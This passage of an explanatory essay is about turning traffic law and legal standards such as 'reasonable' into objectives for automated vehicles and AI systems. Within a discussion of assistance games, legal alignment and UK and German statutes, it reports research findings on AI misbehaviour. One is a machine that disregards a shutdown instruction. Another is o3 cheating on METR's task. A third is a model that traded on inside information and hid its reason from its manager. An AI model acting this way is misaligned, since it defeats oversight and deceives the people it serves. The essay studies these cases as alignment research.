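With no limit on B, the rear car must treat every car ahead as if it were standing still. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues say this would prevent a normal flow of traffic, and they want regulators to set values such as B. A regulator who chose 8 instead of 10 would accept a collision whenever a car ahead braked at 10 at the wrong moment, in exchange for about 290 more cars an hour. Whoever chose B would therefore have to weigh time against safety, even though the formula contains no weight for time.

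*Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) interprets the model as an obligation not to drive aggressively and a permission to drive assertively. The difference between the two depends on what a society accepts, so the engineers can't derive it from the laws of motion.

Changing the objective from avoiding crashes to avoiding blame can also lead to a faster crash, as Censi and colleagues showed with a ranking that they say captures the idea of the model. Their simulated car was travelling at 9.5 metres per second when two vehicles appeared about 12 metres ahead, one in its own lane and one in the opposite lane, both moving slowly towards it. The researchers had limited its braking so that it needed almost 13 metres to stop. When all collisions counted equally, the car swerved and hit the vehicle in the opposite lane, because the longer path gave it more room to slow down. When collisions that were its own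 fault ranked as worse, it stayed in its lane and hit the vehicle that was driving the wrong way, at a higher speed but without being to blame.

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety is stricter than that ranking in one respect. Its fifth rule requires the car to take evasive action when another driver fails to respond properly to a dangerous situation, even though that driver is at fault. But the car need not brake or swerve harder than set limits, or break its duties to other road users. It plans its response on the assumption that the other driver will carry on as before. An objective that counted only at-fault crashes would not require evasive action here, so the rule addresses part of Koopman and Widen's criticism of judging cars by fault.

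### Writing a traffic rule in temporal logic

A more direct approach is to translate existing traffic rules into formulas that a program can check. Temporal logic adds operators such as G ("at every moment") and F ("at some moment") to ordinary logic, so G(speed < limit) means that a car always stays below the speed limit. Signal temporal logic, the version that Halder and colleagues use, also measures how far a path is from keeping or breaking a rule, so a program can compare two violations. The survey *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (2025) cites translations of rules for motorways and intersections.

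Rule 129 of Britain's Highway Code covers a road with double white lines where the nearer line is solid. Drivers must not cross or straddle the line unless it is safe and they need to enter premises or a side road. They may also cross if necessary, provided the road is clear, to pass a stationary vehicle, or to overtake a bicycle, horse or road maintenance vehicle moving at 10 miles per hour or less. One possible translation is

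G( over the line → (entering and safe) or (necessary and clear and (stationary or slow)) )

The arrow means "only if", and the other terms are abbreviations for the conditions in the rule. Each of them requires a decision that the rule leaves to drivers and courts:

- **Over the line.** The translator must decide whether a wing mirror counts. Chang and colleagues tested a similar choice in a rule about keeping to the correct side of the road, using a dataset in which people had compared pairs of driving paths. When they checked only the centre of the car instead of the whole car, their ranking preferred a different path in 69 comparisons, and the rule that decided the comparison changed in 171.
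- **Stationary.** A van whose driver is delivering a parcel is stationary, but so is a car waiting at a red light. Without a minimum time or some way of recognising a queue, the program could overtake the whole queue.
- **Necessary.** If the van will leave in 20 seconds, the car may not need to pass. The program needs a maximum wait, which is again a price for time.
- **Clear.** If passing takes eight seconds, an oncoming car at 80 km/h covers about 178 metres in that time. Road authorities often paint solid lines where drivers can't see far ahead, so the car may never see enough clear road.

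The operator G causes another problem. Suppose the road is clear when the car pulls out, but an oncoming vehicle appears while the car is beside the van. The formula is then violated, although the driver did nothing wrong. A translator could require the road to be clear only when the car pulls out, but then this rule would not require the car to react to the oncoming vehicle.

The translation also omits a duty to return to the lane, which seems too obvious to state. Halder and colleagues include this duty in their example of a broken-down vehicle. One path avoids a collision and makes the most progress, but stays on the wrong side of the road. They rank this path below one that makes similar progress and eventually returns to the lane.

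"Safe", "clear" and "necessary" remain standards in the formula until someone replaces them with numbers. Halder and colleagues regard the vagueness of natural language as a defect that formal logic removes, but they also cite user studies that cast doubt on how well people can interpret such formulas. A legislature that voted on such a formula might therefore not know what it had approved.

### How often does recorded driving break the rules?

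Hajieghrary and colleagues checked 25 formal rules against recorded driving, which they describe as human, in 150 scenes from a public Waymo dataset. Each scene lasts about 19 seconds, and the researchers chose complex ones. These are six of the rules:

| Rule | What breaks it | Share of time without a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Clearance at the side | An object within 1.25 m | 55% |
| Lane intrusion | Less than 2.5 seconds from a sideways collision | 81% |
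| Following distance | Less than 2.5 seconds behind the next car, or less than 3.75 seconds from hitting it | 86% |
| Pedestrian crossings | More than 2 m/s near an occupied crossing | 93% |
| Red lights | More than 1 m/s within 15 m of the light | 98% |
| Speed limit | More than 0.8 m/s over the limit | 99.5% |

The percentages count time when a rule didn't apply as time without a violation. If there was a car ahead only half the time, for example, the drivers broke the rule for following another car for 28 percent of that half.

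These figures don't show that the drivers were dangerous. Hajieghrary and colleagues warn that the thresholds need to be recalibrated before anyone treats the percentages as absolute measures of compliance. A driver who slows down smoothly for a red light breaks the rule by rolling through the last 15 metres at more than walking pace. The rule for stop signs forbids speeds above 0.5 metres per second within five metres of the sign, so a driver who makes a full stop breaks it when moving off again.

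A broken rule also doesn't prove that two rules conflicted, because a driver may follow too closely for no good reason. The researchers' own controller provides better evidence, since it was designed to follow all its rules at once. It relaxed its rule about staying on the route about 17 percent of the time, its rule about road edges 4.9 percent, its collision buffer 2.5 percent and the speed limit 1.6 percent. The buffer was three metres between the centres of two vehicles, so relaxing it didn't necessarily mean a collision. Some of these violations may also have been avoidable, because a squared penalty is almost zero for tiny violations.

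Driving software breaks rules more often in tests designed to find violations. Chang and colleagues ran two driving programs through simulated scenes, including some based on real crash reports, while a search program varied the details to find failures. The driving programs broke at least one rule in 77 to 99 percent of the runs, depending on the program and the type of scene. *Towards Lawful Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes a legal monitor that checked 20 automated driving systems at a Chinese national competition. The cars drove on real roads among virtual vehicles, in 15 situations that the researchers designed to provoke violations. Neither test can show how often the same systems would break the law on an ordinary day.

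### When is breaking the rule the right choice?

Courts sometimes excuse people who break a safety rule for the sake of safety. In *Tedla v. Ellman* (1939), two pedestrians in New York were walking on the side of the road that a statute forbade, because traffic was much heavier on the other side, when a car hit them from behind. The state's highest court held that breaking the statute did not in itself make them negligent, since the legislature could not have meant a safety rule to put people in greater danger.

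A program could apply the same idea by comparing the risk of obeying a rule with the risk of breaking it. To prevent it from driving through red lights for tiny gains, its designers could require a margin m:

break the rule only if R(obey) − R(break) > m

A large m makes the car predictable, but it also makes the car follow the rules in some situations where doing so is dangerous. A small m lets the car break the rules in more of those situations, but makes it less predictable and more dependent on its own estimates of risk. Even with a suitable m, this exception wouldn't allow the car to pass the stopped van in the first example, because waiting was the safest option. Crossing the line there requires a reason other than safety, such as the delay to the passenger and the traffic behind.

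Chang and colleagues describe two real cases that look alike if judged only by a rule about lanes. In one, a scooter rider fell into the road in front of a Waymo car, which swerved into the next lane and almost crossed into oncoming traffic. In the other, a Tesla entered the oncoming lane to avoid a large puddle. Chang and colleagues interpret this as putting comfort ahead of staying on the correct side of the road.

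A list that forbade leaving the lane would have prevented both manoeuvres, unless its designers had written an exception for fallen riders. A risk limit might have allowed both if the oncoming lane was empty. A ranking of collisions first, lanes second and comfort third would have let the car leave its lane for the rider but not for the puddle, which is probably what most people would want. But the ranking works only if the car classifies the puddle correctly, because water deep enough to make a car lose control is a safety problem.

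The right order also depends on the situation. Chang and colleagues suggest that an ambulance on duty may put progress above the rules of the road, and that a car with weak brakes should give higher priority to keeping its distance. Waymo's school bus recall shows the danger of a wrong order, since the company's software put clearing the way above waiting for the children.

Chang and colleagues compared their default ranking with people's choices between pairs of paths in 92 scenes. The ranking matched the majority's choice in about 81 percent of comparisons, close to the 84 percent for a typical individual. Adjusting the ranking for each scene raised the match to about 86 percent, though a company would need people's judgments about each new kind of scene to do the same.

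In one scene, several pedestrians came close to the car. The default ranking favoured changing lanes to keep more distance, but most people preferred the car to stay on course, because the pedestrians had closed the gap themselves. The clearance rule measured only the distance between them and the car, and didn't account for who had reduced it.

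## Can the machine learn or interpret the standard instead?

The people who compared those paths considered who had closed the gap, although nobody had given them a rule about it. If a program could use judgments like theirs, a legislature might not need to write a complete objective. Researchers have proposed programs that copy past decisions, infer what people want from how they behave, or read the law much as a lawyer does.

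### Copying past decisions

Casey and Niblett describe a shortcut for lawmakers who can't agree on what a law is for but think judges apply it well enough. Their example is the line between employees and independent contractors. Few legislators could say how much that line should depend on tax revenue, unemployment and fairness, but courts have drawn it in many cases. A program can search those cases for the facts that mattered, predict how the same judges would decide a new case, and issue the prediction as a microdirective. The program then follows the judges' collective objective without anyone having written it down.

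The main benefit is consistency, because one unusually harsh judge has little effect on the prediction. People who can foresee the outcome also have less reason to go to court. But a single answer doesn't show how much the judges disagree. Suppose a crash causes $100,000 of harm and the program predicts that 60 percent of judges would hold the driver liable. The driver could expect to pay $60,000 on average before a randomly chosen judge. If the program follows the majority, he pays the full $100,000, while a driver whom only 40 percent of judges would hold liable pays nothing. Charging each driver in proportion to the predicted percentage would preserve the averages, but Casey and Niblett regard this as a dramatic shift in legal doctrine. A court that finds a driver careless doesn't normally reduce the damages on the ground that other judges might have disagreed.

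The program also repeats any mistake that most past judges made. If courts used to excuse drivers who passed cyclists too closely, the program will do the same, even after public opinion has changed. The law may stop developing, because courts that leave decisions to the program produce few new cases for it to learn from.

Jon Kleinberg and colleagues studied bail decisions by training a program to assess the risk that defendants posed, rather than to imitate the judges. According to Casey and Niblett, courts could have used its assessments to detain fewer people while reducing crime by those released. A program trained to predict the judges' decisions would have repeated their errors and missed this possible improvement. The researchers acknowledged that some apparent errors may have been deliberate, since judges can have goals that the study didn't measure.

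Court records are also a weak source for driving because they mostly describe crashes, and only those that the people involved didn't settle privately. A driver who slows down in time leaves no court record, so the program would have few examples of the behaviour it is supposed to produce. Recordings of ordinary traffic supply those examples, but the program would also learn drivers' habits from them, such as the narrow side clearances that Hajieghrary and colleagues found.

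Copying is least reliable in cases without precedent. Casey and Niblett consider rarely litigated areas of law unsuitable for it. A program trained on past cases can produce an answer for a situation that combines black ice, a fallen load and a child on a bicycle, but the answer may depend on a superficial resemblance to some other crash. Engineers could have the program measure how much a situation differs from its training cases and slow the car when the difference exceeds a threshold. They would have to set that threshold, which again means weighing safety against delay.

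### Which reasonable person?

American juries decide whether a driver was negligent by asking what a reasonably prudent person would have done. *The Reasonableness Machine* (Sheppard, 2021) examines how lawmakers might automate this test and compares five readings of it, including average conduct, the Hand formula, social convention and morality. Because the test's wording is vague, supporters of automation can choose the reading easiest to code.

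Sheppard argues that the pace of automation depends partly on how far people will change the law to suit the machine. He gives the deliberately absurd example of a society that could automate its courts at once because it is willing to settle every dispute by spinning a wheel of fortune. Choosing a convenient definition of reasonableness is a milder version of the same thing. He expects lawmakers to be tempted to define reasonable conduct as average conduct because that is comparatively easy to automate, although few legal scholars accept that definition.

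Average driving can be a poor guide to reasonable driving. If half of drivers pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right, the average path goes straight into it. If most drivers speed past a school, the program would treat speeding as reasonable. And as automated cars become more common, the program would increasingly take its standard from other automated cars.

The Hand formula avoids these problems by comparing the burden of a precaution (B) with the expected loss, which is the probability of an accident (P) times the loss it would cause (L). It could also give a program a test of foreseeability, which matters because negligence law generally holds people responsible only for harm that a careful person would have foreseen. The program would treat an accident as foreseeable, and take the precaution, whenever P × L was greater than B.

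In an invented example, a parked van hides part of the pavement. Slowing from 50 to 30 km/h for 50 metres adds 2.4 seconds to the trip, worth about 1.3 cents if an hour is worth $20. If hitting a child causes an average loss of $2 million, the car should slow down whenever doing so lowers the chance of a collision by more than one in 150 million. A fleet would have to pass about 450 million such vans without hitting anyone to check by experience alone that the risk was below that level.

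Whether an accident counts as foreseeable also depends on how the designers describe it. The chance that a pedestrian steps out is much higher than the chance that a seven-year-old on a red scooter does. With a narrow enough description, almost any accident looks unforeseeable. A court chooses a sensible description for the case before it, but a program's designers must choose one in advance.

Sheppard argues that, whichever reading lawmakers adopt, replacing jurors with a machine would deprive ordinary citizens of a chance to take part in government and deliberate together about how people should behave. They would lose that chance even if the machine always reached the same verdict as a jury.

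### Working backwards from a driver who slows down

Suppose a driver usually goes through town at 50 km/h but slows to 30 outside a school. In the speed example, the best speed was (w/4c)<sup>1/5</sup>, where w is the value of an hour and c reflects how dangerous the road is and how heavily the harm counts. A program can work backwards from the driver's speeds to c relative to w. For the best speed to fall from 50 to 30, c must be (50/30)<sup>5</sup>, or about 13, times as high relative to w, so the driver behaves as if accidents mattered about 13 times as much outside the school. Inferring an objective from behaviour is called inverse reinforcement learning. The figure of 13 only illustrates the method, because it relies on the fourth-power curve, which is too steep for town streets.

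The same behaviour can have several explanations. The driver may be slowing for the children or for a speed camera next to the school. Suppose the program initially treats these explanations as equally likely, and its model predicts that he would slow on 90 percent of Sundays for the camera but only 10 percent for the children. If he slows on a Sunday, the probability of the camera explanation rises from 50 to 90 percent. A program that only copied his speed would not need to infer why he slowed, and might speed up if the city moved the camera.

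In 2016, Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Stuart Russell and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, modelled this kind of inference as a cooperative game, now usually called an assistance game. A person and a machine both try to achieve the person's objective, but only the person knows what it is. This gives the machine a reason to watch, ask questions and accept correction, and the person a reason to teach. For example, a driver who wants the car to learn to slow down near schools might do so earlier and more obviously than usual.

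### Treating the written objective as evidence

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues applied similar reasoning to written objectives in 2017, in a method they called inverse reward design. Ordinary software treats its reward function as a complete statement of what the designer wants. With inverse reward design, it treats the function as evidence about what she wants, given the situations she had in mind when she wrote it. The method assumes that

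P(written objective | true objective) ∝ e<sup>βV</sup>

Here V is how well the car would drive in those situations if it followed the written objective, judged by the true objective. The number β measures how good the designer is at choosing a written objective that works there. The program then uses Bayes' rule, the standard way to revise probabilities given new evidence, to work out which objectives are likely to be the true one.

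A designer who thinks only of motorways might write an objective that doesn't mention children. When the car later reached a school, ordinary software would give children a weight of zero. But on a motorway with no children, the car would have driven the same way whatever weight they were given. The omission is therefore no evidence that children don't matter, and the program should consider a wide range of weights for them. If it also plans cautiously, the car will slow down near the school.

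In one of the researchers' simulations, the designer gave scores for crossing grass and dirt but hadn't thought of lava. A robot that took the scores literally crossed the lava, while one that used inverse reward design and planned cautiously usually went around it.

The method still requires the program to recognise children as something that might matter. It also requires a limit on caution. If the car gives every unfamiliar object the worst plausible weight, a new kind of bus shelter could make it stop, and a street full of new objects would again lead to a speed limit of zero.

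### When does the machine accept correction?

Several of the same researchers also analysed when a machine would let a person switch it off. A similar choice arises when a car's program has to decide, under uncertainty, whether to pass a school at 40 km/h instead of 30 during the holidays. In this invented example, the program estimates a 70 percent chance that people would welcome the higher speed, which would then gain 3 points. It estimates a 30 percent chance that they would object, perhaps because the school runs a holiday club, in which case the higher speed loses 5 points. Staying at 30 scores zero.

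1. If the car speeds up without asking, it scores 0.7 × 3 − 0.3 × 5 = 0.6 on average.
2. If it asks a supervisor who always answers correctly, it speeds up only when people would welcome it and scores 0.7 × 3 = 2.1.
3. If the supervisor gives the wrong answer with probability e, asking scores 2.1 − 3.6e, which is better than 0.6 as long as e is below about 42 percent.

The car therefore asks even a rather unreliable supervisor. But if it assigns a 99 percent probability to people welcoming the higher speed, asking is worthwhile only if the supervisor is wrong less than about 1.7 percent of the time. The machine defers only if it is uncertain enough about what people want, compared with how often it expects their corrections to be wrong. If it were certain, it would gain nothing by asking.

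This makes mistaken confidence dangerous. Ryan Carey showed in 2018 that a machine with the wrong model of people's goals could disregard an instruction to shut down, even though it was trying to serve those goals. Deferring to people also does harm when their correction is wrong, as when a human assistant's mistake led a Waymo car to pass a school bus in Austin.

Assistance games also leave open whose objective the machine should learn. A driver's speed shows how he weighs his own time against risk, including risk to children who had no say in it. A robotaxi that learned only from its passengers might infer that most of them want to go faster. If the car must also serve pedestrians and other drivers, someone again has to choose how much weight to give each person's wishes.

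### Reward functions as incomplete contracts

Dylan Hadfield-Menell and the law professor Gillian Hadfield compared reward functions with contracts in their 2019 paper *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*. Economists have long recognised that contracts are incomplete, because the parties don't foresee every event, describing the ones they do foresee takes time, and a court can't verify some of the facts that matter. Reward functions are incomplete for much the same reasons.

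The difference is that law and social norms fill gaps in a worker's contract, but they don't automatically fill gaps in a reward function. In one of their examples, a robot earns points for carrying boxes across a room, and someone puts a vase in its path. The reward function doesn't mention vases, so the robot knocks it over. A worker paid by the box would walk around the vase even if his contract didn't mention it. He knows that his employer would object, that the law might make him pay for the damage, and that others would think badly of him. Likewise, a courier who is paid per parcel doesn't usually drive along the pavement to save time. A program that earns points for progress has no such reasons unless its designers supply them.

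The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom used contract theory to show in 1991 that a strong reward for a measurable task can draw effort away from tasks that nobody can measure, so a weaker reward may work better. This is an argument for giving journey time less weight in a driving objective when the designers can't measure consideration towards cyclists. But Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield think a machine would eventually have to fill gaps as people do, by predicting what the community would accept.

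### Standards as instructions

John Nay, a Stanford researcher and co-founder of an investment firm that uses AI, thinks the law already has words for filling these gaps. In *Large Language Models as Fiduciaries* (2023), he argues that people should use standards such as "reasonable" when instructing a language model. Courts have applied these words to so many situations that a short phrase can convey far more than a formula of the same length.

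His main example is an automated financial adviser. A client tells it to maximise her expected wealth at retirement, and it takes enormous risks. She then tells it to maximise the probability of a comfortable minimum, and it accumulates assets that look valuable but would collapse in price if she tried to sell them. Finally, she tells it to also act as her fiduciary. Fiduciary duty is the legal obligation of trustees, company directors and some advisers to serve another person's interests. If the program has learned how courts apply that duty, the instruction should rule out many harmful strategies that the client could never list.

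For people, Kaplow argues, rules take more work to write and standards take more work to apply. Nay argues that part of this comparison reverses for a language model. Teaching the model a standard takes a lot of work, but applying it afterwards takes little, even in situations that nobody has listed. This assumes that the teaching succeeds.

In *Law Informs Code*, Nay (2023) extends the argument to public law. He proposes using statutes, court opinions and methods of legal reasoning to teach AI systems what society values. He considers democratic law a more legitimate source than surveys or the ethical views of a company's employees, but concedes that democratic law also reflects who has held political power.

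Even simple rules leave gaps when people turn them into code. Sheppard and Nay both cite a 2013 experiment in which 52 programmers separately wrote software to enforce speed limits. The programs issued different numbers and types of tickets for the same driving because the programmers made different assumptions. This supports Nay's claim that rules are less definite than they look, but it doesn't show that language models would agree on what "drive reasonably" requires.

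### The fiduciary experiment

In 2021, machines that could interpret standards still seemed a long way off. When Sheppard asked Apple's assistant Siri to set an alarm for a reasonable wake-up time, it tried to name the alarm "at a reasonable wake up time" and asked when it should ring. He cited an expert estimate that machines would need decades to approach human understanding of meaning, and decades more for context.

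About 15 months later, Nay published a test of whether language models understood fiduciary duty. He began with more than 18,000 American court opinions from 2018 to 2022 that mentioned a breach of the duty, and kept the 1,000 that discussed it most. An OpenAI model, text-davinci-003, divided each opinion into steps consisting of a situation, an action and the court's view of that action. In one step, a bank left members of its employees' pension plan in costlier funds than necessary, and the model recorded the court's view as negative. After the model helped filter out unsuitable opinions, just over 500 remained, typically with seven steps each.

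Nay then gave several models the situation and the action, and asked them to predict the court's view. A small OpenAI model from 2020 was right 27 percent of the time, text-davinci-002 73 percent, and its successor, text-davinci-003, 78 percent. Always giving the same answer would have scored about 50 percent. The small model may have scored lower than that because models could also answer "unsure", which never counted as correct.

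These systems are now long out of date, and the experiment was a weak test even then. The model that scored highest had also written the answers, and Nay called the results provisional because paralegals had not finished checking them. In the example he prints, three of the six steps start from what the plaintiffs alleged, so the recorded view may reflect an accusation that the court never decided. Some descriptions also reveal the answer. A model can guess that a court disliked a bank that "failed to monitor" its investments without knowing any fiduciary law. The experiment shows rapid improvement in predicting such labels, but it doesn't show how a model would invest someone's money.

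### Legal alignment and law-following AI

Later work treats legal interpretation as one part of a larger effort to design AI systems that follow the law. Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026) survey this research in *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*. Designers can make the content of legal rules a system's target, have the system interpret its instructions using legal methods, or borrow legal structures such as fiduciary duty. Kolt and colleagues regard legal compliance as a minimum, because much harmful behaviour is lawful.

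Cullen O'Keefe, one of the contributors, also uses the narrower term "law-following AI". Nay quotes a definition of this as a system designed to "rigorously comply" with a defined set of human laws, using legal techniques to interpret them. A law-following robotaxi would stay within the speed limit even if a late passenger or its own company told it to hurry. Engineers could build such a car without the law treating it as a legal person, though O'Keefe and others have also proposed placing legal duties directly on AI systems.

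Someone still has to choose how the machine interprets the law. Kolt and colleagues list the method of interpretation among the decisions that designers must make, along with the jurisdiction and how certain they need to be that the system complies. A textualist follows the ordinary meaning of a law's words, while a purposivist asks what the law was meant to achieve. If a van broke down beside a solid line that the law forbids anyone to cross, a car programmed to follow the textualist method would wait behind it indefinitely. A car programmed to follow the purposivist method might treat the line as a way to prevent head-on crashes, check that the road is empty and pass. Legislators who required the machine to interpret the law, but didn't choose a method, would leave that decision to the manufacturer.

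Perfect compliance can also be undesirable. Legislatures write many laws assuming that people will sometimes break them and that the police won't always enforce them. Kolt and colleagues give the example of an automated car that never exceeds the speed limit, even in a medical emergency. But they warn that systems which choose which laws to follow could undermine the equal application of law. One answer is for the machine to apply exceptions already in the law, such as the defence of necessity, which excuses some violations that prevent a greater harm.

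Testing is at an early stage. Most evaluations measure how well models perform legal tasks, and few measure whether models obey the law in their own actions. A model might pass an exam on traffic law and still drive unlawfully.

### Do models judge reasonableness as people do?

In *The Silicon Reasonable Person* (2025), the law professor Yonathan Arbel compared language models with people in randomised experiments with more than 10,000 simulated judgments. Some models reproduced patterns in what people considered reasonable. When judging negligence, they gave more weight to social cues than to economic efficiency, as people did. This suggests that a model trained on human writing may come closer to a jury's idea of care than a program that calculates B, P and L. If people pay too little attention to rare but serious risks, however, the model may make the same mistake.

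Agreement on average can hide unstable answers in particular cases. The model that sorted crash reports for Jang sometimes changed its answer because of irrelevant details, although that task was easier than judging how someone drove. Human judges can be inconsistent too, but their errors tend to differ between judges. If all the cars in a fleet run the same model, they may make the same mistake whenever a particular detail appears.

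Kolt and colleagues also warn that models whose answers vary by chance could make important decisions more arbitrary. If a model gives its usual answer 98 percent of the time, a fleet that uses it and faces the same situation 10,000 times a day will get a different answer about 200 times. Engineers can remove much of the randomness by always selecting the most likely answer, but an irrelevant detail can still change which answer is most likely.

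### Is understanding the purpose enough?

A model that understands a law's purpose may still not pursue it. OpenAI's o3 cheated on METR's task even though it could tell that the user wouldn't want this. In a similar experiment by Jérémy Scheurer and colleagues, cited by Kolt and colleagues, a language model managing a simulated portfolio traded on inside information and hid the reason from its manager, even though it had recognised that such trades were forbidden. Better scores on tests like Nay's would not rule out this behaviour, because such tests measure only whether a model can tell what a court would think.

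Nay proposes to connect understanding with behaviour through reinforcement learning with legal feedback, in which legal judgments provide the reward during training. For driving, a language model could score simulated trips for reasonableness. Training would favour whatever the model scored highly, including unsafe driving that it wrongly rated as reasonable. The model's scores would still be a proxy for the legal standard, and they would be harder to inspect than a written proxy.

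Time is a more practical limit. At 50 km/h, a car travels almost 14 metres a second. If a language model takes two seconds to interpret "drive reasonably" after a child steps into the road, the car travels about 28 metres before responding. With a simpler controller that reacts within a tenth of a second, the car travels no more than 1.4 metres before responding, but the controller can't take the purpose of a statute into account in that time.

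Engineers could divide the work between the language model and the controller. As the car turns into the street, the language model has several seconds to take account of the school, the time of day and the row of parked cars, and could lower the speed to 20 km/h. If a child then runs out, the controller brakes according to limits and weights the engineers set in advance. This works for choosing an approach speed, which may have mattered more than reaction time in the Santa Monica collision. It doesn't help when the car must decide within a tenth of a second whether to brake hard in front of a lorry or swerve towards a cyclist, so the engineers still have to put numbers on those risks beforehand.

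## What have legislators written for automated vehicles so far?

Several governments have recently written laws on automated vehicles, and their provisions take four main forms. An outcome target sets a required level of safety, such as a maximum number of deaths per hour of driving. A conduct standard describes how the vehicle should drive. A constraint forbids certain actions by the vehicle. A process duty may require the company to run tests, document risks or hand over data.

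### Britain's self-driving test

Under the UK's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, the transport secretary may authorise a vehicle only if it can drive itself "safely and legally". "Safely" means "to an acceptably safe standard", and "legally" means with "an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic infraction". Both definitions require risk to be kept to an acceptable level, but the Act does not set that level. The test also depends on where and when the vehicle will drive, so the same car could pass for a quiet suburb and fail for central London.

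Once a car is on the road, a single traffic infraction gives the transport secretary grounds to suspend or withdraw its authorisation. The transport secretary doesn't have to use this power, so how much law-breaking Britain tolerates will depend on how officials use it.

To guide these decisions, the transport secretary must write a statement of safety principles with two aims. Automated vehicles should be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and British roads should be safer with them than without them. A fleet can meet one aim and miss the other. Suppose a trip carries 2 units of expected harm with a careful and competent driver, 4 with an average driver and 0.1 by bus, and an automated trip also carries 2. If 100 automated trips replace 100 trips by average drivers, total harm falls from 400 to 200. If they replace 30 of those trips and 70 bus trips, total harm rises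 from 127 to 200, and the fleet misses the second aim. Automated cars with 3 units of harm per trip would make roads safer if they replaced average drivers, but would miss the first aim.

The authorisation scheme was not in force by 12 June 2026, and the transport secretary can't authorise any vehicle under it until both Houses of Parliament have approved a statement of safety principles. The government published a draft for consultation on 17 June. According to the law firm CMS's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*, the consultation closed on 9 September, and full implementation of the Act is expected in the second half of 2027.

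### Is "careful and competent" an average, a threshold or an ideal?

The phrase "careful and competent" comes from the law on human drivers. Under Britain's Road Traffic Act 1988, a person drives carelessly if their driving falls below what would be expected of a competent and careful driver. A court applies this test to one piece of driving after it has happened, and only has to decide whether the driver fell short. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 uses nearly the same words to define a "level of safety", which describes many journeys taken together.

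The government's benchmark is higher than the standard of the average driver. The Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026), the consultation paper that contains the draft statement, explains that the average includes drivers who are drunk, distracted, or competent but not always careful. PACTS (2024), a British road safety body, also considers the benchmark high.

The draft calls the benchmark a minimum, so it is a threshold, but someone has to choose the drivers who set it. The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, has in mind a driver good enough to enter the training programme for driving examiners. People at the British government's public workshops suggested the advanced driving test. The draft statement would compare vehicles with British drivers who are "unimpaired, not distracted and follow traffic rules", and an invented example shows how much each of these conditions can matter:

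| Human drivers included | Miles (millions) | Injury crashes | Crashes per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 100 | 400 | 4.0 |
| Without impaired or distracted drivers | 90 | 240 | 2.7 |
| Also without rule-breakers | 70 | 120 | 1.7 |

An automated fleet with 2.5 crashes per million miles would be safer than the first two groups but more dangerous than the third. If officials kept removing lapses until none remained, they would be left with an ideal driver who crashes only when somebody else makes a mistake. The Law Commissions, which advise the government on law reform, considered a similar standard as a separate option, based on a driver who never causes an accident through their own fault. The department notes that one company already compares its software with an "ideal human driver", who may count as careful and competent under some definitions.

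The benchmark therefore lies somewhere between the average driver and the ideal one, and the Act doesn't specify where. It is also hard to measure because nobody records how many miles people drive while sober, attentive and law-abiding. Police reports can show that a driver who crashed was drunk, but not how far other drunk drivers travelled without crashing.

### Why Britain chose behaviour over a number

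Some people asked the department for a numerical target, such as a certain percentage fewer collisions than human drivers. The department declined, partly because early fleets will be too small to produce statistically significant results. About 1,600 people die on British roads each year, and vehicles travel some 330 billion miles. By the same calculation as for American roads, a fleet would need to drive about 620 million miles without a death to show that it was safer than average. A pilot of 100 cars that each drove 50,000 miles a year would take more than 120 years to cover that distance.

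The department adds that risk varies between types of road, that some police forces have had problems with their collision data, and that collision figures arrive too late to help with authorisation decisions. Its draft therefore sets out ten principles that describe behaviour an examiner can test. For example, vehicles should follow traffic law and the Highway Code, respond to hazards proactively, behave predictably and interact safely with the emergency services. Two government agencies have already adapted the assessment framework for human driving tests to automated vehicles.

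The department expects vehicles that behave like careful and competent drivers to be as safe as those drivers, so it uses behaviour as a proxy for safety. A learner who checks the mirrors and slows near a school during a half-hour test probably understands danger in general, so the examiner can infer something about how the learner would handle situations the test didn't include. Software that a company has tuned to pass the same test may lack that understanding. The Act provides some protection against this by requiring the transport secretary to monitor how the fleet performs after authorisation and publish a report every year.

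Respondents to the government's earlier call for evidence disagreed about how high the standard should be. Some thought that matching careful and competent humans was unambitious for machines that don't get tired. Industry respondents replied that nobody had defined a higher standard that regulators could measure, and that a stricter British standard would depart from international rules. One respondent feared that overcautious automated cars would provoke aggressive driving by humans. The Department for Transport chose the lower standard, arguing that a higher one would delay the cars and their safety benefits. This argument is reasonable if the cars are safer than the drivers they replace, but it is also a judgment about how much risk to accept to deploy them sooner.

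None of the ten principles mentions journey time or keeping traffic moving, and the sixth is that vehicles should "minimise risk" to occupants and other road users. A program given the list as its objective could score almost perfectly by keeping the car legally parked. The list works only because a minister reads it and because the Act is about vehicles that travel. An examiner may still take time into account, since British driving tests count undue hesitation as a fault.

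### Germany's ranking of legal interests

Germany's Act on Autonomous Driving, in force since 28 July 2021, allows cars without a driver in approved areas, according to the law firm Luther's *Special Newsletter Autonomous Driving* (2021). The act added section 1e to the Road Traffic Act. In the Library of Congress's summary (2021), a car's accident avoidance system must be designed to avoid and reduce damage, and must give the highest priority to human life if an accident is unavoidable. If the car can't avoid endangering one person or another, it must not weight their lives by personal characteristics.

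These provisions follow the recommendations of an ethics commission that the German government had set up. The Bundestag's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und des Pflichtversicherungsgesetzes* (2021), the bill as the government submitted it, gives the government's reasons for them. The government argued that no law could list every dilemma, so a general framework for programmers was more appropriate than rules for individual cases. The framework also had to respect the constitution's guarantees of human dignity and the right to life.

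The statute ranks *Rechtsgüter*, interests that the law protects, such as life, health and property. This ranking applies when the car can't avoid harming one interest or another. It gives a clear answer if the car must hit either a person or a fence, but real software usually has to choose between probabilities. Suppose a fallen load blocks a country road and the car can't stop in time. It has two options, with invented figures:

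| Manoeuvre | Chance that someone dies (per million) | Property damage |
|---|---|---|
| Brake and hit the load | 2 | $20,000 |
| Swerve onto the verge | 3 | $500 |

If the program treats any reduction in the risk to life as more important than any amount of property damage, it brakes. Braking causes $19,500 of extra damage to lower the risk by one in a million, or $19.5 billion per life saved. That is more than 1,300 times the official American value of a statistical life.

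A programmer could instead check only whether each option puts a life at risk. Both do, so they rank equally, and the program swerves to protect the property. But it would also swerve if the chance of a death on the verge were 300 in a million, which can't be what the legislature wanted. A third programmer could avoid both results by ignoring differences in risk below some threshold. The threshold would then determine how much extra risk to life the program accepts to protect property, as it does in any strict ranking.

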